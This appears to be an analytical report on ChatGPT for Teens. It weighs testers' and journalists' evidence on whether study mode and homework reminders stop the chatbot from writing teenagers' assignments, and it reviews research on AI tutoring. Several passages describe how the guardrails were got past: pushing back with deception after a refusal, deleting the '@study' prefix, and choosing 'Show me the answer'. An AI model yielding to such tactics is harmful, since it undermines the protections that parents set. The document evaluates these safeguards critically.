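The complaint also wouldn't undermine the homework results, even if OpenAI had meant it to. Testers saw "@study" in front of their messages during Study Hours, which shows that the parent's schedule had taken effect. The 17-year-old's account had no linked parent, so a delay in linking couldn't have affected it. The tests with study mode off didn't rely on a parent's settings either.

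During a review of the draft, OpenAI told the Youth AI Safety Institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and it later added this to a help page. The institute replied that some of its test accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and that it stood by its interpretation. It published no similar exchange about homework, where the two sides largely agree on the facts.

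OpenAI separately told Axios that it had consulted education experts and teens and deliberately chosen a flexible design for Study Hours over a hard parental lock (Fried, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says*). Fried concluded that some of the dispute came from different ideas of what the safeguards are for. That seems right for Study Hours but less convincing for the homework reminders. OpenAI said the reminders would "redirect" teens to study mode, but the testers who ignored them got every assignment done in ordinary ChatGPT.

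Siegel told Fried that the August announcement felt like marketing that "was not backed up with the engineering work". This criticism applies more to the features that arrived weeks late than to Study Hours, because OpenAI had already built a study mode lock for ChatGPT Edu.

OpenAI could challenge the homework figures during the draft review, before publication, and the institute says it made factual corrections where they were warranted. OpenAI could not approve or edit the findings. Its statement to Marketplace, which accompanied a broadcast four weeks after the assessment came out, still did not dispute any of the homework numbers.

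### The institute's funding

The Youth AI Safety Institute gets part of its money from the AI industry, including Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. It also lists philanthropic backers, such as the Walton Family Foundation and the Hewlett Foundation. It started with an annual budget of $20 million, according to a CNN report carried by the Colorado broadcaster KRDO. Its list of funders gives no amounts, so readers can't tell how much of the budget comes from companies whose products the institute tests.

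Common Sense Media says funders have no say in the research, and the OpenAI Foundation has publicly supported this arrangement. The foundation's head of AI resilience, Wojciech Zaremba, says on the institute's website that "independent evaluation and public accountability matter". These statements can't rule out subtler influence on which products the institute tests first or how severely it words its conclusions.

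Common Sense Media also has a policy interest in the results. It wrote the California ballot measure that it and OpenAI backed in January 2026. Common Sense Media (2026) said the measure would require companies to use age assurance (methods of establishing a user's age) and give parents control over their children's AI use. Evidence that OpenAI's age prediction and parental controls are weak helps the case for such a law, which is a reason to look closely at the institute's choices of wording and severity, such as treating an intentional exit from Study Hours as a failure.

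## What individual testers found, including a New York Times columnist

Like Common Sense Media's testers, some journalists got finished homework out of ChatGPT for Teens. A Business Insider reporter did so on launch day, and Brian X. Chen, a consumer technology columnist at the New York Times, reported in October that the new mode still did a user's homework. A principal and a student who tried it for the education news site EdSurge had a better experience, though neither seems to have pressed it for a finished assignment.

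### Brian X. Chen's column

The Star ran Chen's column under a headline about "my conversations" with ChatGPT for Teens, so Chen evidently used the chatbot personally. According to the summary below the headline, the new mode includes a study tool, "but it still does a user's homework".

The headline and summary don't give the age on Chen's account, the assignments, the study settings, what ChatGPT wrote or any reply from OpenAI. The headline describes Chen as "very worried", but the worry may have been more about other topics than homework.

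The "it" in the summary is ambiguous. If it means the study tool, Chen got finished homework with study mode on, either because the model didn't follow its tutoring instructions or because Chen chose the option to see the answer. If it means the new mode as a whole, Chen may have asked with study mode off, which is the default. The second reading seems more natural, and it matches the institute's tests with study mode off, in which ChatGPT completed every assignment after the launch.

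Chen's column probably first appeared between 7 and 10 October, although some accounts date the finding to November 2026. The Star published the column at 10 a.m. Malaysian time on 11 October, when it was still the evening of 10 October in New York, and the New York Times probably ran it before then. The summary mentions a children's safety nonprofit that "says the chatbot flunked its tests". This is almost certainly Common Sense Media, which published its rating on 7 October. A later reprint could explain the November date, and there is no sign of a second article by Chen on the subject.

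The column draws on both Chen's trial and Common Sense Media's tests. The two appear to be separate, because the summary presents the nonprofit's tests as a further point after the homework finding. However, Chen may have read the nonprofit's assessment before trying the chatbot. If so, the trial would still confirm that the homework controls fail for someone outside the institute, but it wouldn't show that an ordinary user would find a way past them without help.

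### Business Insider's launch-day test

Joshua Nelken-Zitser of Business Insider ran his test seven weeks before Common Sense Media published its results, so he can't have relied on them. Tangermann's *ChatGPT for Teens Is an Immediate, Dismal Failure* (2026), on the technology site Futurism, described his test the next day.

Nelken-Zitser opened an account for an invented 15-year-old and compared it with an adult account. He asked both for an "800-word essay due tomorrow" about the biggest themes in Arthur Miller's *The Crucible*. The adult version wrote it. The teen version first refused, but after a little pushback it produced a 608-word "model essay" and encouraged him to revise it before submitting it. He then got it to write a 776-word essay with about as much detail as the adult one. He concluded that getting past the guardrail had taken "some patience and a little deception".

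The initial refusal is a little surprising, since OpenAI presents homework reminders only as suggestions. Tangermann doesn't mention a reminder or say whether study mode was on, so it isn't clear what caused the refusal, and it might have been chance.

The refusal may also be consistent with the institute's results, since the institute may well have counted a run as a completion if ChatGPT refused once and then wrote the essay.

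Nelken-Zitser could get the essay by continuing to ask. He didn't need to delete a prefix or select "Show me the answer", as in the bypasses that the institute measured. His trial therefore adds to the institute's results, although it may only show that persistence works when study mode is off.

The "little deception" may be the hardest part for OpenAI to fix. Tangermann doesn't explain what Nelken-Zitser told ChatGPT, but a student could claim that an essay is for a blog or that the teacher has asked for a sample, and ChatGPT usually can't check. Better detection of homework requests would be much less effective against students who lie than against those who are honest about what they want. Locking study mode would be harder to get around, because the tutoring instructions would apply whatever reason the student gave.

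ChatGPT called the first essay a "model." Teachers often give students model essays to learn from, but one that answers the exact question due tomorrow is also a finished assignment. Advising the student to revise it doesn't stop the student from handing it in.

Nelken-Zitser also asked for the solution to a difficult algebra question from the SAT, a US college admissions exam. The teen and adult versions gave effectively the same solution. This is weaker evidence of a failure, because students often prepare for the SAT by reading worked solutions, and there may be no assignment they are avoiding. Still, Nelken-Zitser apparently got the solution without the kind of discussion shown in OpenAI's algebra example.

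An OpenAI spokesperson told him that the company was still working on the feature, which "is just rolling out today". That was a reasonable response on 18 August, given the gradual rollout. It became less convincing later, because the institute was still getting finished assignments in its second round of tests and Chen's column came out in October.

Tangermann's verdict of "Immediate, Dismal Failure" is too strong to base on two requests made on the first day. He also writes that OpenAI never explained how it estimates a user's age, but in January the company had published a list of the signals it uses. His article is more useful for its details of Nelken-Zitser's test than for its verdict.

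### EdSurge's principal and student

Two weeks after the launch, EdSurge published a more favourable review, Weldon's *A Principal and a Student Reviewed the New ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The reviewers were Laura Yeager, an elementary school principal in Oklahoma, and Annie, an 11th-grader at Auburn High School in Alabama, whose last name EdSurge withheld.

Yeager asked ChatGPT for a study guide to *Of Mice and Men*, and it instead asked her to think about the relationships among the characters and the meaning of certain events. She liked that it encouraged critical thinking rather than giving her a list of facts to memorise. When she posed as a 15-year-old who wanted to make money quickly, ChatGPT suggested babysitting and odd jobs, and repeatedly warned her about people who offer teens fast cash for illegal activities.

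Yeager's study guide and Nelken-Zitser's essay on *The Crucible* both came from requests about a standard school text, and ChatGPT initially held back both times. Nelken-Zitser got his essay by pushing, but Weldon doesn't report that Yeager asked again. She may have met the same kind of guardrail without testing whether it would hold.

The comparison also shows a drawback of holding back. A study guide is a fairly ordinary request for a student, and many teachers hand them out. A teen who has read the book and wants to review the plot before a test could reasonably be annoyed by the result Yeager liked.

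Annie used study mode as a Spanish tutor, which made sense because nobody in her family speaks the language. It started with basics such as verb conjugation to assess how much she knew, then moved on to harder material, gave her practice problems and pointed out patterns that would help her remember the rules. She liked its encouraging tone, which let her make mistakes without fear.

Her main complaint was that ChatGPT sometimes seemed to forget how she had asked it to teach her. As a conversation got longer, its responses could become shorter or drop the format she had requested. She was describing her own instructions, not OpenAI's instructions for study mode. But study mode also depends on the model following written instructions, so its tutoring might weaken in a similar way during a long session. Nobody has published a test of this for ChatGPT for Teens. A test would be worth doing because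 students could gradually get more direct answers without trying to bypass study mode.

Neither reviewer reported trying to leave study mode, and Weldon's descriptions of homework reminders and Study Hours come from OpenAI's announcement. The review therefore gives no direct evidence of whether students would stay in the mode. Yeager said that "teens who want to will still find ways to plagiarize and take shortcuts", and pointed out that many other AI programs are available. She thought the product could greatly benefit highly motivated students and help those whose parents are at work or don't know the material.

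Yeager also suspected that OpenAI had built the product partly to reduce its liability and move some responsibility back to parents. She said it requires parents and teachers to know the tool at least as well as the teens who use it. This is a problem for Study Hours, since a parent has to know about the "@study" prefix to realise that a teen can delete it. Yeager wouldn't use ChatGPT for Teens in her classroom if she were still teaching, because she thinks students need to hear a teacher work through difficult ideas aloud.

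Annie was more optimistic. She said students need to understand the basics of a subject before they can think creatively about it, and that ChatGPT is good at teaching those basics. She added that students still have to reach their own conclusions rather than rely on it to do all their thinking.

Much of what Annie liked had been available since July 2025. Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces*, which predates ChatGPT for Teens, was less positive. When asked for help with a hypothetical calculus class, study mode explained some important concepts but also produced the equivalent of two pages of dense, textbook-style writing. That seems inconsistent with the ban on essay-length responses in the instructions Willison extracted.

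Study mode did better when the Edutopia reviewer asked it to slow down and check for understanding. The reviewer noted that a more experienced learner would know to ask for this. A struggling 14-year-old might not, and would have good reason to leave study mode by pressing Backspace when faced with two pages of calculus. The reviewer had the most trouble with an argument essay, the kind of assignment where students are probably most tempted by a finished answer.

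### How much one person's trial can show

Nelken-Zitser's essay comes from a single trial, but that is enough to show that ChatGPT could write homework for an account with a stated age of 15 when the request was obviously for school. He needed no technical skill, so a teenager could plausibly do the same.

His trial can't show how often this happens. If ChatGPT complied with only 5% of such requests, one tester in 20 would still get an essay on the first attempt. The institute's 80 completions out of 80 are much more informative.

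News coverage can also make failures look more common than they are, because a reporter who gets an essay has a better story than one who gets a tutoring session. Suppose ten reporters each try once, and ChatGPT has a 10% chance of writing the essay each time. There is about a 65% chance that at least one reporter gets the essay, and readers may never hear about the others. Favourable reviews call for the same caution, since Annie's good experience with Spanish doesn't show that study mode usually tutors well.

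A low success rate wouldn't necessarily reassure a parent, though, because a teen can keep trying. It then matters how many attempts a bypass takes and how soon most teens would give up. It's hard to judge when teens would give up from reporters' tests, because reporters are looking for a failure and have a professional reason to continue. Annie, the only actual teenager among these testers, wanted to learn Spanish, so she may not be typical either.

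The small trials would be more useful if testers published the full chat, the study settings and the number of failed attempts. Other people could then repeat the same request on a new account to find out whether OpenAI had fixed the problem or the first tester had been lucky.

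## How the education press and South African outlets reported it

Education sites mostly treated Common Sense Media's October rating as a safety story, while South African outlets linked it to final exams. Much of this coverage repeated the assessment without new testing, so it adds little evidence about the homework controls, but it shows roughly what parents and teachers were likely to hear about them.

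### Safety before homework

On the day the rating came out, Education Week, a US trade newspaper for schools, published *ChatGPT's 'Teen Mode' Is Unsafe for Students, Report Concludes* (Klein, 2026). The summary below the headline is about ChatGPT's failure to alert parents promptly to unsafe conversations, and neither the headline nor the summary mentions homework. This focus on safety matches the main reasons for the overall rating.

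The homework results may not apply to schools that use ChatGPT Edu, because the institute tested personal accounts and some Edu workspaces lock study mode.

Two days before the rating, Education Week covered an OpenAI panel in Washington on responsible AI for teenagers in *At OpenAI Forum, Discussion Focuses on Stronger Teen Safety Measures* (Langreo, 2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, moderated the panel, and the speakers included Arthur C. Evans Jr., who heads the American Psychological Association. According to the article's summary, the panelists suggested ways to encourage companies to develop responsible products. The photo description called ChatGPT for Teens "learning-first" and gave its aims in nearly the same words as OpenAI's launch announcement. Photo descriptions often come from an event's organisers, so this is a small lapse at most. But Education Week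 published both OpenAI's description of the product and the institute's rejection of it within three days.

KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, also led with safety on its education site, MindShift. The summary of its article, *ChatGPT for Teens Has Special Safeguards*, mentions a chatbot that talks to teens like a friend and doesn't tell parents about conversations on self-harm. Early in the article, the institute's Tom Siegel recommends that teens not use ChatGPT for now.

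KQED republished an NPR story that the Ohio station WCBE also carried, as Chatterjee (2026), *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*. Someone who saw it on both sites might think that two newsrooms had looked into the product. The shared headline, which ends with "finds most don't work", is blunter than the Youth AI Safety Institute's summary, in which some protections "held up" and others failed.

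Leading with safety was reasonable, because a missed alert about a suicidal teenager could matter far more than a finished worksheet. But homework is a much more common reason to open ChatGPT than a crisis, and parents who had set Study Hours needed to know that their child could delete the prefix, which they couldn't learn from a headline about failed safeguards.

### De Bruyckere's closer look at study mode

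Pedro De Bruyckere, an education researcher who blogs about new studies, discusses study mode before parent alerts in *US watchdog warns about ChatGPT for teens* (2026). In the heading of the study mode section, he writes that the mode works "only if you want to study". He then calls the missed alerts "much more serious" and explains that homework was not the reason for the negative recommendation.

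De Bruyckere found the assessment through Axios and hadn't seen ChatGPT for Teens himself, so his post adds no tests. But he reports some of the institute's most informative homework figures, which show how often ChatGPT completed an assignment in full with study mode on. The table compares them with the results with study mode off.

| Test condition | Completed before launch | Completed after launch |
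|---|---|---|
| Age 13, study mode on | 70% | 18% |
| Age 17, study mode on | 0% | 88% |
| Study mode off | About 80% | 100% |

The two accounts with study mode on moved in opposite directions, so a journalist who looked at only one could truthfully have reported that study mode had become much better, or much worse, at withholding finished work. The drop from 70% to 18% is good news for OpenAI, but it was easy to miss in coverage that described study mode only as easy to bypass.

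De Bruyckere blames the weakness on the "Show me the answer" option. That fits the 17-year-old's account, in which a pop-up with that option appeared in 90% of responses and ChatGPT completed 88% of the assignments.

It fits the 13-year-old's account less well. All of the study mode percentages are consistent with 40 runs per account. If the institute used that number, the younger account saw the pop-up in 17 runs and got a completed assignment in 7, while the older account saw it in 36 and got 35. Even if every completion came through the pop-up, the option produced finished work less than half the time for the younger account and almost every time for the older one. The reason isn't clear, because age wasn't the only difference between the accounts.

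De Bruyckere is also more careful about the assessment's limits than the headlines were. He notes that it is a product assessment rather than a peer-reviewed experiment, that testing took place only in the United States, and that "Unacceptable Risk" is a category in Common Sense Media's own framework. He adds that some of the protections "clearly do" work.

### Repeating the assessment and adding to it

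Klein, Chatterjee and De Bruyckere all reported on the same assessment, so their articles would have repeated any mistake the institute might have made in scoring the homework tests. The number of outlets that reported an easy bypass is therefore very weak evidence that the finding is right.

Two other pieces, Brian X. Chen's column in The Star and EdSurge's review by a principal and a student, added evidence from using the product. Both trials were small, but unlike articles based only on the institute's assessment, they could have contradicted it.

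Weldon's EdSurge article combined useful first-hand observations from the outlet's two reviewers with a stronger version of OpenAI's claim about homework reminders. Weldon wrote that the reminders "will redirect" teens to study mode, while OpenAI had said only that they "can".

### The rating arrives in exam season

In South Africa, the rating came out six days before matric, the final school exams in Grade 12. *From AI tutors to maths clubs* (Pongweni, 2026), an article in the newspaper Daily Maverick, reports that the 2026 exams ran from 13 October to 26 November with a record 962,832 candidates. Of these, 815,051 were full-time and 147,781 part-time.

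The timing gave local outlets a reason to cover an American assessment. But matric candidates are typically 17 or 18, and part-time candidates are often older, so many were too old for ChatGPT for Teens. The homework findings matter more for learners in lower grades, who also write year-end exams.

Getting past study mode also matters less during exams than during term. Students can't take ChatGPT into the exam room, and a student who asks it for a worked solution to an old exam question may be revising sensibly. The danger is that students read solutions instead of practising, which neither the reminder nor the answer pop-up can easily detect.

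### IT-Online and iAfrica

The technology news site IT-Online published *Overhaul needed as risky AI meets SA's curriculum* (Gibson, 2026) two weeks after the rating, when matric was already under way. The article first summarises the failed parent alerts and missed crisis referrals. It then turns to study mode, as a point "of particular interest" to parents of schoolchildren, and describes it in one sentence as easy to bypass.

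That sentence is accurate, but a parent couldn't do much with it. Gibson doesn't explain how the bypass works or mention Study Hours.

The next sentence reports that OpenAI "has disputed aspects of the methodology". Because this comes straight after the mention of study mode, readers could easily think OpenAI disputes the homework finding, which OpenAI's statement didn't mention.

iAfrica, a news site that covers technology across the continent, published its version the next day. The opening description of Common Sense Media in Whitehead (2026), in *ChatGPT For Teens Rated With 'Unacceptable Risk' For Teens*, is word for word the same as IT-Online's. Its headline goes on to say that the rating came "just as thousands of learners in SA gear up for final exams", which closely follows a sentence in Gibson's article.

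The two articles therefore almost certainly share a source. The description of Common Sense Media could have come from the organisation's publicity, but the line about South African exams probably didn't. The most plausible source is a press release for Hessen's company, since Gibson's article is built around her comments and includes her portrait. iAfrica could also have adapted IT-Online's article. Either way, readers shouldn't treat the two as independent reports.

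Gibson quotes no education official, teacher or examiner. Pongweni reports that preparations for the exams were complete, citing a media briefing that Siviwe Gwarube, the minister of basic education, held four days after the rating. This coverage includes no response to the ChatGPT findings from the education department, teachers or examiners, but it's possible that nobody asked them.

Work done during the year counts for a quarter of the final mark in most matric subjects, so assignments completed by a chatbot could affect results even though the exams are supervised. A teacher or examiner could have said whether this was already happening.

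### Hessen's case for curriculum-based tools

The only commentator in IT-Online's report is Leora Hessen, who founded the AI tutoring platform HelloAida.ai. She sells an AI tool built around South Africa's national curriculum and argues that the country's learners need such tools.

She argues that learners lose out when a chatbot does their thinking, because children develop critical thinking and problem-solving when adults guide them to work things out for themselves. She began to worry when her daughter started using ChatGPT. She doesn't want to keep AI away from learners, because those with access will keep using whichever platform answers fastest. In her view, they have a choice between a platform designed for the South African curriculum and one that exposes them to the open internet, with its biases and invented facts.

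According to Gibson, Hessen's main criticism of general-purpose models is that they "do not know the sequence of the South African curriculum". She says they also don't know how a concept is examined in November. Her alternative is a tutor that draws on curated material and leads learners towards an answer without giving it to them.

Hessen is probably right that curriculum fit helps. A chatbot that teaches a maths method from an American textbook could confuse a learner whose exam requires a different one. But she overstates how little of the curriculum general models cover. South Africa's education department publishes its curriculum documents and past exam papers online, where developers can collect them as training data. Learners can also upload past papers to ChatGPT. A curated tool may still be more dependable, but Hessen would need a comparison to show this, and the article doesn't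 include one.

Curriculum fit also has little to do with the problem the institute found. A tool that follows the South African syllabus could still write a learner's essay, and ChatGPT's study mode can withhold an answer on any syllabus. For homework, the important question is whether the learner can switch off the tutoring, and the article doesn't explain how HelloAida handles a learner who insists on an answer.

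Her point about speed also counts against her own product, because learners who choose whatever answers fastest can leave HelloAida for ChatGPT as easily as they can leave study mode. The institute's findings are a reason to doubt ChatGPT's homework controls, but they don't suggest that a rival tutor would do better, since the institute didn't assess HelloAida in these tests.

Hessen could be right despite her commercial interest, since someone who builds a tutoring tool may know a lot about how learners use one. The bigger problem is that IT-Online quoted only her. A teacher could have explained whether curriculum mismatch is a real nuisance in class.

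### AI tutors as exam support

Other South African coverage in the same weeks presented AI tutors as a way to prepare for matric. In an article published a week after the rating, Pongweni included free AI tutors, online revision platforms and community maths programmes among the options for families who can't afford private tuition.

Some of the encouragement came directly from vendors. The day before the rating, the technology site ITWeb carried a press release from Saving Grace Education Group, *AI meets SA education* (2026), offering Grade 12 learners free use of the company's AI tutor. The company says the tutor follows CAPS, South Africa's national curriculum. A learner asks a question, gets an explanation with a visual on an interactive board, and can then ask for clarification.

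Like Hessen, the press release cautions that AI shouldn't replace a learner's critical thinking. However, the tutor's advertised sequence begins "Ask, Explain, Visualise", so, unlike study mode, it explains before it checks what the learner can do. This may suit a candidate whose exam is a few weeks away, but it also makes tutoring harder to distinguish from giving answers.

In the trade press, Bizcommunity's *AI in the classroom* similarly argues against banning AI and says schools should choose suitable tools that don't do learners' thinking for them.

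These recommendations conflict less with the warnings about ChatGPT than they might seem to, because a general chatbot can be risky for teenagers while a narrower tutor is useful. But being local, free or based on the curriculum doesn't make a tutor safe or effective, and the vendors' descriptions are no substitute for tests like the institute's. Such tests would be useful because demand is high. *Two in Three Learners Use AI Chatbots to Prepare for Exams* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that two-thirds of learners in a four-country Oxford University Press survey used AI chatbots to prepare for exams.

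### Teachers who are changing homework

Well before the rating, some teachers had stopped relying on chatbots to withhold answers. *The end of homework?*, published in September 2026 by the US education news site The 74, reports that teachers across the country were rethinking homework, assigning less of it or dropping it. Its reporter, Greg Toppo, describes a concern beyond cheating, which is that students who hand assignments to AI also miss the struggle that makes learning last. In support, he cites a study of 3.2 million maths problems that students worked on through ALEKS, an online learning platform.

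Al Rabanera, a maths teacher in Fullerton, California, tells each new class that he knows they use AI. He no longer sends home problems that students can paste into a chatbot. One unit, on buying a car, covers interest rates, monthly payments and credit scores. He has also replaced routine problem sets with individual poster projects and design challenges in class. For practice, he often has students write their own word problems about things that interest them.

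Unlike Study Hours, changes like these don't depend on a student's age, account or choice of chatbot. That matters in Rabanera's classes, where some students are as old as 19, too old for ChatGPT for Teens. Moving work into class is his most dependable change, because he can watch students do it. The others are easier to get around. For example, a chatbot can write a word problem about basketball in seconds. The request may look less like homework than a worksheet does, so ChatGPT's reminder might not appear.

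The 74 offers a different kind of evidence from the institute's. Rabanera's experience shows how a teacher can respond when students can easily get finished answers, but it can't show how many teachers have done the same or whether their students learn more.

Yvette Renteria, Common Sense Media's chief program officer, doubts that schools can solve the problem by banning AI. In an EdSurge opinion piece, *Pause AI in Schools. But Not Before You Do This First*, she compares school bans to abstinence-only sex education. She argues that a ban may put a "speed bump" in front of students who want an easy answer, but won't stop them from using AI for schoolwork, so they need the skills to use it well.

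Her argument is slightly at odds with the institute's call to keep teens off ChatGPT until OpenAI fixes it. The two positions don't contradict each other, since she is advising schools and the institute is mainly making a demand of OpenAI. But if students ignore school bans, many would probably also get around an adults-only rule by entering a false birth date.

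## Experiments and surveys on AI homework help

When a teen leaves study mode and gets a finished essay, the main harm is probably that they don't learn what writing it would have taught them. The best evidence on this comes from a field experiment in a Turkish high school. An ordinary chatbot helped students solve many more practice problems, but they then did worse on an exam taken without it. A version that gave hints largely avoided this harm but didn't raise exam scores.

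### The Turkish maths experiment

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) compared students who practised maths with and without GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The experiment took place in autumn 2023 and involved nearly 1,000 students in ninth to eleventh grade, in about fifty classrooms, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Most students in those grades are 14 to 17, about the same age as the users of ChatGPT for Teens.

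There were four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the maths curriculum. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised with the help available to their group, and then they took an exam with no help at all. The three groups practised with different resources:

- The control group had its textbook and notes.
- The plain chatbot group also had a GPT-4 chatbot that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT.
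- The tutor group had GPT-4 with instructions to give hints and withhold the answer. The researchers also gave this version the correct solution to each problem and teachers' notes on common mistakes.

| Group | Practice problems solved, compared with control | Exam score without AI, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Tutor version | 127% more | About the same |

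These are relative differences, not percentage points. If students in the control group solved 30 of 100 practice problems, those with the plain chatbot would solve about 44 and those with the tutor about 68. If the control group then averaged 60 on the exam, the plain chatbot group would average about 50 and the tutor group about 60.

Practice scores can rise while exam scores fall because the practice score measures what the student and the chatbot can do together, while students take the exam alone. According to The Hechinger Report, students in the study who had the plain chatbot often just asked for the answer. Each answer they copied raised their practice score but took away a chance to try the problem and find out which step they didn't understand.

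Students in the tutor group solved more than twice as many practice problems as the control group but learned about the same amount, so even good hints can make students look more capable than they are. A parent who sees better homework marks after turning on Study Hours therefore can't conclude that the teen is learning more.

The students who used AI, even high achievers, were too optimistic about how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's publication. A teen who regularly skips the tutoring may therefore not notice a problem until a test.

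It isn't clear how much of the tutor's advantage came from withholding answers. The tutor had the correct solutions, while the plain chatbot got only about half the problems right, so some students may have learned wrong methods from it. Study mode doesn't get a teacher's solutions, although models have improved enough since 2023 to need them far less for school maths. Better models could reduce the harm by making fewer mistakes, or increase it by making answers safer to copy.

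The exams came right after practice, so the 17% difference doesn't show how much students would lose over a school year. The loss could grow as later topics build on earlier ones, or shrink if students revise properly before their real exams.

### OpenAI's trial of study mode

OpenAI tested study mode in a randomised trial with over 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics, and published early results in *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026). One group studied with Google Search, YouTube and other traditional online resources, with AI-generated overviews switched off. The other two groups each used a different version of study mode, and swapped versions between subjects. The study sessions before each exam were nominally 40 minutes long.

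In microeconomics, students with study mode scored roughly 15% higher than the group without AI. In neuroscience they scored slightly higher, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. OpenAI reports that onboarding and technical problems reduced the time some students spent studying with the mode, which could have hidden a real benefit in neuroscience, but only the microeconomics result is evidence of a benefit.

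The trial also doesn't compare study mode with ordinary ChatGPT, so it can't show what difference deleting the "@study" prefix makes for a teen. Ordinary ChatGPT might have produced the same 15% gain or a larger one, or it might have done harm, as the plain chatbot did in Turkey.

OpenAI later described these results less carefully. Its *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (July 2026) cited "promising gains in student performance" from early evaluation of tools like study mode, without mentioning the neuroscience result or that the participants were in college.

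OpenAI used the trial to argue for a new set of measures, the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, which tracks outcomes such as persistence and motivation over time, as well as recall. Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning*, a post on the university's AI advice site, is openly cynical about a company inventing a new measure to show that its product works. The suspicion is reasonable, although the suite includes validated third-party tests. Exam scores may also miss effects that parents care about, such as students giving up sooner.

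When OpenAI announced the suite in March 2026, no long-term study had established how generative AI affects learning, according to Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* (2026). A much larger trial could help answer that question. Researchers at the University of Tartu and Stanford were then studying the suite with nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18 over several months.

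### Other trials of AI help

Ordinary AI doesn't always reduce learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, some with AI and some without. All took one test immediately afterward and another a week later, both without AI. Those who had used AI scored higher on the first test and, by a smaller margin, on the second. The provost's office at Middlebury College, where both authors work, funded the study.

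The gain lasted for students who used the AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. This fits the case for study mode well, but students seem to have chosen how to use the AI. Those who asked for explanations may already have been more interested in the topic, and might have remembered more anyway.

The assignment was also timed and supervised. Students with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and searching, which probably explains part of the gain. At home, a teenager who gets an essay in 20 seconds can spend the saved time on anything, so the same tool could easily have a worse effect.

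*AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2024) also found, across three studies in university programming courses, that AI could help or harm learning, depending on whether students used it to support their own work or to replace it.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial of AI tutoring with 165 students in British secondary schools, who used the online maths platform Eedi. Human tutors checked each message that Google's LearnLM model drafted and approved the vast majority without edits. Of the students who had this help, 66.2% answered the first question of the next unit correctly, compared with 60.7% of those whose human tutors worked without AI.

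Google and Eedi both had a commercial interest in the result, and the trial was exploratory. Still, it's encouraging that a model could tutor teenagers about as well as people do, at least when a person supervises it. Study Hours don't provide that supervision. The trial also had no group that could ask for the answers, so it couldn't measure how much learning students would have lost by getting them.

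KQED reports that the Harvard physics lecturer Gregory Kestin and colleagues built an AI tutor that reveals one step at a time and encourages students to try a problem before it shows the answer. The tutor outperformed in-class active learning, which usually works better than a lecture. But the students were at university, and their own instructors had designed the tutor for the course.

Some research measures only the quality of the finished work. In August 2026 OpenAI described an experiment with more than 1,000 students, run by Bocconi University researchers in collaboration with OpenAI economists. Access to ChatGPT improved the quality and coherence of the students' work (*Better answers, broader thinking*, 2026). That result is useful for a workplace, but for homework it is like the practice score in Turkey, because it doesn't measure whether the students could do the work alone afterwards.

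### Could students leave the tutor?

Most of the trials either kept students in the tutoring condition or didn't report how many left it, so they provide little evidence of how well a default tutoring mode would work if teens could leave it.

| Trial | Students | Help they received | Could they get a direct answer instead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | High school, Turkey | GPT-4 tutor with teachers' solutions | The tutor group did not have the plain version |
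| OpenAI | College | Study mode | Use varied between students; OpenAI gives no count of those who left |
| *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* | Secondary school, UK | LearnLM with a human tutor checking | A human tutor decided what to send |
| Contractor and Reyes | Undergraduates | Ordinary AI | Yes, throughout |

The Turkish tutor group was therefore closer to an Edu workspace that requires study mode than to a family using Study Hours. Its results show what can happen when students stay with a tutor during practice, but not what happens when they can leave study mode by pressing Backspace.

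OpenAI's trial comes closer, because students didn't all use study mode to the same extent. OpenAI measured the effect of being offered the mode, however much a student used it (an intention-to-treat effect), which is the right kind of measure for a default. If only 60% of students had really used study mode, and the offer had done nothing for the rest, a 15% average gain would mean a 25% gain among those who used it. But OpenAI doesn't report what share of students really used the mode, or whether those who lost interest switched to ordinary ChatGPT, switched to Google or used nothing instead.

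The college students in OpenAI's trial also had little reason to leave study mode. They were revising for an exam and had no worksheet to hand in, so a finished answer would have saved them very little work. A 15-year-old with an essay due tomorrow has a much stronger reason to leave, so the trial probably underestimates how many teens would.

Some AI tutors let students get the answer without leaving the tutor. In early tests, a chatbot for university maths proofs often gave answers directly. Its designers then told it to use questions instead. It would still give an answer if a student specifically asked, and *Generative AI alone may not be enough* (2025) explains that the designers didn't intend to prohibit this outright. Study mode has a similar design, with its "Show me the answer" option.

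Study mode itself may have had the same weakness well before the teen product came out. *TeachLM* (2025), a paper about training AI models to teach, describes informal tests of the learning modes from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on topics from quadratic equations to Latin. ChatGPT's study mode still appeared to "give away answers with minimal prompting", but the paper gives no success rate. OpenAI could have fixed the problem since then, so this is weak evidence about the current version. It does suggest that locking study mode on might not be enough if a student could get the answer by asking again.

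Students are probably most likely to leave study mode when they get stuck. *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026) surveyed 330 students and found that 73.7% wanted a tutor's help when they were stuck partway through a problem. How a tutor responds then could matter a lot, but *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) found no earlier study of whether tutors that withhold answers change their help when a student stays stuck.

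### How many students use AI, and how many have it do the work

Surveys usually count any use of AI for schoolwork, whether a student asks for an explanation of photosynthesis or a finished lab report. Requests for finished work are much harder to measure, partly because students may not want to admit to them.

| Survey | Whom it covers | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, autumn 2025 | US teens | More than half get help with schoolwork from AI |
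| Survey covered by NPR, October 2026 | Teens | Four in five use chatbots for schoolwork and emotional support |
| Oxford University Press, October 2026 | School learners in four countries | Two-thirds use chatbots to prepare for exams |

The Pew data come from *How Teens Use and View AI*, which Pew Research Center published in February 2026. Pew ran the survey from 25 September to 9 October 2025, almost a year before ChatGPT for Teens launched. The schoolwork figure comes from Northeastern University's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Teens. What do teachers think?*

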